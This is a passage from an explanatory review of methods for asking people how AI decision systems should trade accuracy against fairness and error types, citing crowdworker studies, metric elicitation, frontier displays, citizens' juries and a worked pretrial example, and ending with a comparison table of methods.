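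### Choosing among whole models

People can also compare complete models by their measured performance. In one exercise, 739 crowdworkers each took on one of four stakeholder roles and ranked five models. Their priorities matched their assigned roles and did not change when they were given information about the other stakeholders. This may show only that people can guess what a role requires. Dong and colleagues found that non-claimants overestimated how far real welfare claimants would accept AI, so asking people to play a role cannot replace asking the people concerned.

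Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, showed people individual decisions instead of rates. Each of 837 American crowdworkers completed twenty tasks. In each task, they saw the race, expertise and actual hiring result of ten job applicants, along with two models' predictions, and chose the model they thought was better. The researchers then estimated each worker's weights on seven measures of performance and fairness and grouped the workers into five clusters. About 89% of the workers were in two clusters that showed no clear preference on any fairness measure.

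The design makes those weights doubtful. The two models disagreed about only two applicants, so exactly one model was right about each. By chance, the same model would be right about both in roughly half the tasks, so it would make no errors and the other would make two. That leaves about ten choices with a trade-off from which to estimate seven weights. The measures also overlap. Wrongly predicting that someone would be hired lowers both precision (the share of predicted hires who were hired) and specificity (the share of unsuccessful applicants whom the model predicts correctly). The two large clusters differed mainly in which of these two measures they favoured, and the overlap alone could produce such a split.

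A computer can learn more from each answer by using the earlier answers to choose the next comparison. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) introduced this approach for classifiers, systems that sort cases into classes such as dangerous and harmless. An expert says which of two classifiers is better, and the computer searches for the scoring formula that best explains those answers.

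The invented pretrial frontier, on which the crime rate multiplied by the false positive rate equals 500, can illustrate the idea. Suppose a court official compares two systems on this curve with crime rates c₁ and c₂, where c₁ is lower. Moving to c₂ removes 500/c₁ − 500/c₂ points of false positives and adds c₂ − c₁ points of crime. The reduction in false positives per added point of crime is therefore

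(500/c₁ − 500/c₂) / (c₂ − c₁) = 500 / (c₁ × c₂)

If the official prefers the system with less crime, one point of crime must matter more to them than that many points of false positives. If they prefer the other system, the point of crime must matter less.

| Less crime | Fewer false positives | Official prefers | One point of crime is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% crime, 25% false positives | 25% crime, 20% false positives | Fewer false positives | less than 1 point of false positives |
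| 25% crime, 20% false positives | 40% crime, 12.5% false positives | Less crime | 0.5 to 1 |
| 20% crime, 25% false positives | 33.3% crime, 15% false positives | Less crime | 0.75 to 1 |

This also uses bisection, but to narrow down an exchange rate instead of a limit. The average rate in Bansak and Paulson's survey, 0.79, would fit all three answers. Every system in the table is attainable, so the official never has to judge an impossible one.

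The 2018 paper proves that its search needs few questions and tolerates some error. The 2022 thesis *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* describes the procedure as robust to mistaken comparisons and to errors in measuring the classifiers. The thesis also covers scoring formulas that divide one weighted sum by another, as precision does. These results assume that the expert's preferences follow such a formula. An official who rejects every system with more than 20% false positives, whatever its crime rate, has no constant exchange rate between false positives and crime. The method is also better suited to one expert with time to answer than to thousands of residents who disagree.

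Researchers can also show people the whole frontier and let them pick a point on it. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, built a display that does this for models that predict reoffending. People used one control to trade false positives against false negatives and another to trade overall errors against the disparity between groups. On one frontier, cutting the disparity between Black and white defendants from 158 errors to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651, or about three extra errors for each one-error cut in the disparity.

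The analysis included 286 crowdworkers. Those who explored a text version of the display answered 66% of the questions about trade-offs correctly, compared with 56% for those who explored a graphic version and 37% for those who had no display. The improvement was large, but it was measured with only two questions. People who used a display did not rate their own understanding any higher.

They picked very different models. Some chose the middle of the range, where total errors were lowest, while others minimized one kind of error. The display led about 22% of people to trust such algorithms more and 25% to trust them less, some because they now saw that a developer could adjust the model to produce almost any result. One of six criminal justice experts whom Yu and colleagues interviewed said that the display makes the trade-off clear but "cannot help with the normative questions".

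A person's choice of a point on a smooth frontier also implies an exchange rate, because someone satisfied with that point would not gain by moving slightly either way. On the invented curve, the rate equals the false positive rate divided by the crime rate, so someone who picks 25% crime and 20% false positives values a point of crime at 0.8 points of false positives. The inference fails for people who pick an end of the range, since they might have gone further, and for people who leave the control where they found it. A researcher can test for people leaving the control alone by starting it at a random position.

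Stakeholders can also set the weights themselves. In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) let them divide weight between accuracy and eight measures of fairness. The measures come from three either-or choices:

- Compare similar individuals, or compare whole groups.
- Accept differences in merit between groups as they stand, or treat them as the result of injustice.
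- Count everyone, or count only people who truly qualify.

Each measure is a ratio between groups, so 1 means equality. A common legal test for discrimination uses 0.8 as its threshold. Stakeholders can negotiate over the weights, which makes their disagreements explicit.

But few people know what a weight of 30% would do. The result depends on how the developer divides up the measures. Equal weights on accuracy and all eight fairness measures would give fairness eight ninths of the total. On the invented frontier, equal weights on the crime rate and the false positive rate lead to a system where both are about 22%. If the developer lists the false positive rate separately for two groups and weights all three rates equally, the resulting system's crime rate rises to 32% and both false positive rates fall to 16%. Stakeholders who set weights should therefore see the resulting system before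 they agree to it.

### Deliberation and reasons

All the methods so far assume that people understand what they are judging. In a citizens' jury, members of the public spend several days hearing evidence, questioning experts and discussing the issue before they vote. Van der Veer and colleagues ran two such juries in the United Kingdom, with 18 people each, on whether to prefer AI systems that were more accurate or ones that were easier to explain. The jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare, but in recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as highly. Some wanted explanations so that rejected people could learn what to improve, which matters less to a patient who needs the right diagnosis.

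A jury provides the judgement of people who have had time to change their minds, but it can't replace a survey of the public. With 36 people, an even split has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and the true uncertainty is larger because jurors influence one another. The jurors also chose among a few fixed systems, so their votes don't measure how much accuracy they would trade for explanation.

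Written explanations are a cheaper way to collect reasons. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 Americans about automated decisions on prison sentences, hiring, mortgages or medical insurance. For each trade-off, respondents picked one of four options and explained why. In hiring, for example, the options ranged from an AI that "strongly favors brunettes" but is otherwise correct to one that favours nobody but is highly incorrect.

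In each setting, between 68% and 80% of Bosri and colleagues' respondents chose one of the two more accurate options, whereas a small majority in the larger study by Mourali and colleagues chose the more equal algorithm. Judging by their explanations, the results may differ because many of Bosri and colleagues' respondents did not see favouritism as serious harm. One wrote that "favoring one group is better than marginalizing the group", and others reasoned that at least everybody else would get a correct result. Mourali and colleagues had described a disadvantaged group that suffered more mistakes. The accuracy on offer also differed. The fairest option in Bosri and colleagues' study was "highly incorrect", while the more equal algorithm in Mourali and colleagues' study was at most 20 points less accurate.

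Respondents also regarded a wrong decision as unfair in itself, whichever group it affected, so for them choosing between accuracy and fairness partly meant choosing between two kinds of fairness. In a conjoint survey, the same view would appear as a large weight on accuracy, and an analyst might conclude that the public cares little about fairness.

When fairness conflicted with keeping people's data private, most respondents chose fairness for prison sentences (63%) and hiring (76%), but most chose privacy for mortgages and insurance. The settings also differed in what a leak would reveal, such as a criminal record in hiring and a mental health problem in insurance. Some respondents explained that employers should know about a criminal record anyway. The results may therefore reflect the kind of information at risk more than the kind of decision.

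Asking people for their reasons also has weaknesses. People may justify a choice with an argument they didn't use when making it. Bosri and colleagues report themes and quotations, but not how many people gave each reason. They also described the four options in words rather than numbers, so no one can calculate from them how many wrong decisions respondents would accept for a given reduction in bias.

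### Choosing and combining methods

*Patient Preferences to Assess Value IN Gene Therapies*, a plan for a haemophilia survey, describes how the researchers chose among nine methods. Their criteria included whether each method could estimate trade-offs, show how much people differ and work with few respondents. Similar criteria apply when choosing how to ask people about an AI system's error rate.

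| Method | What it gives for an error rate | Burden on respondents | Main bias | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjoint survey | Average weights, or a curve | Moderate, about 5 to 15 choices | Depends on the ranges and attributes shown | Several features that may interact |
| Direct question or ranking | An order | Low | People name what they think they should, and imagine different ranges | Finding out what worries people |
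| Best–worst scaling | A weight for each item or level | Low to moderate | People don't have to give anything up | Long lists, and people who find choices hard |
| Stated limit | A threshold for each person | Low | Accuracy costs nothing | A first look at expectations |
| Threshold questions | A break-even point for each person | Low, about 5 to 7 choices | Opening number, and early mistakes | One number left to set |
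| Matching question | An exact break-even point | One hard question | Guesses and round numbers | Experts used to the units |
| Metric elicitation | An exchange rate for one person | Moderate, and requires expertise | Assumes a fixed kind of formula | A few accountable experts |
| Frontier display | A point on the frontier | High, with explanation | Starting position, and a pull to the middle | Choosing among systems that exist |
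| Weights set by stakeholders | Weights | High | Depends on how the developer divides up the measures | Negotiation |
| Jury or interviews | Reasons, and sometimes a vote | High for juries, moderate for interviews | Few people, and influence within the group | Contested questions, and checking wording |

Combining methods is worthwhile because each can expose a mistake that another would miss. The pretrial survey left the best threshold for detention in doubt because "crime rate" was ambiguous. More answers to the same question would not have settled which reading people had in mind, but a dozen interviews in which people explained their choices aloud might have.

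Before a conjoint survey, researchers can interview people to learn which attributes they care about and whether they understand the wording. They can then ask a short round of threshold questions to find where opinion changes. If most residents' limits lie between 4 and 12 wrongful refusals per hundred, most of the survey's levels for that attribute should fall in that range, provided the city could buy systems that perform at those levels.

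Showing people the frontier after the survey can check the survey's results. Based on the average weights in the pretrial survey, most people should choose a point near 25% crime and 20% false positives on the invented curve, though individual choices would vary. If most people instead choose about 15% crime and 33% false positives, they are treating a percentage point of crime as worth 2.2 percentage points of false positives, nearly three times the survey's figure. The court should find out why the results differ before it sets a threshold.
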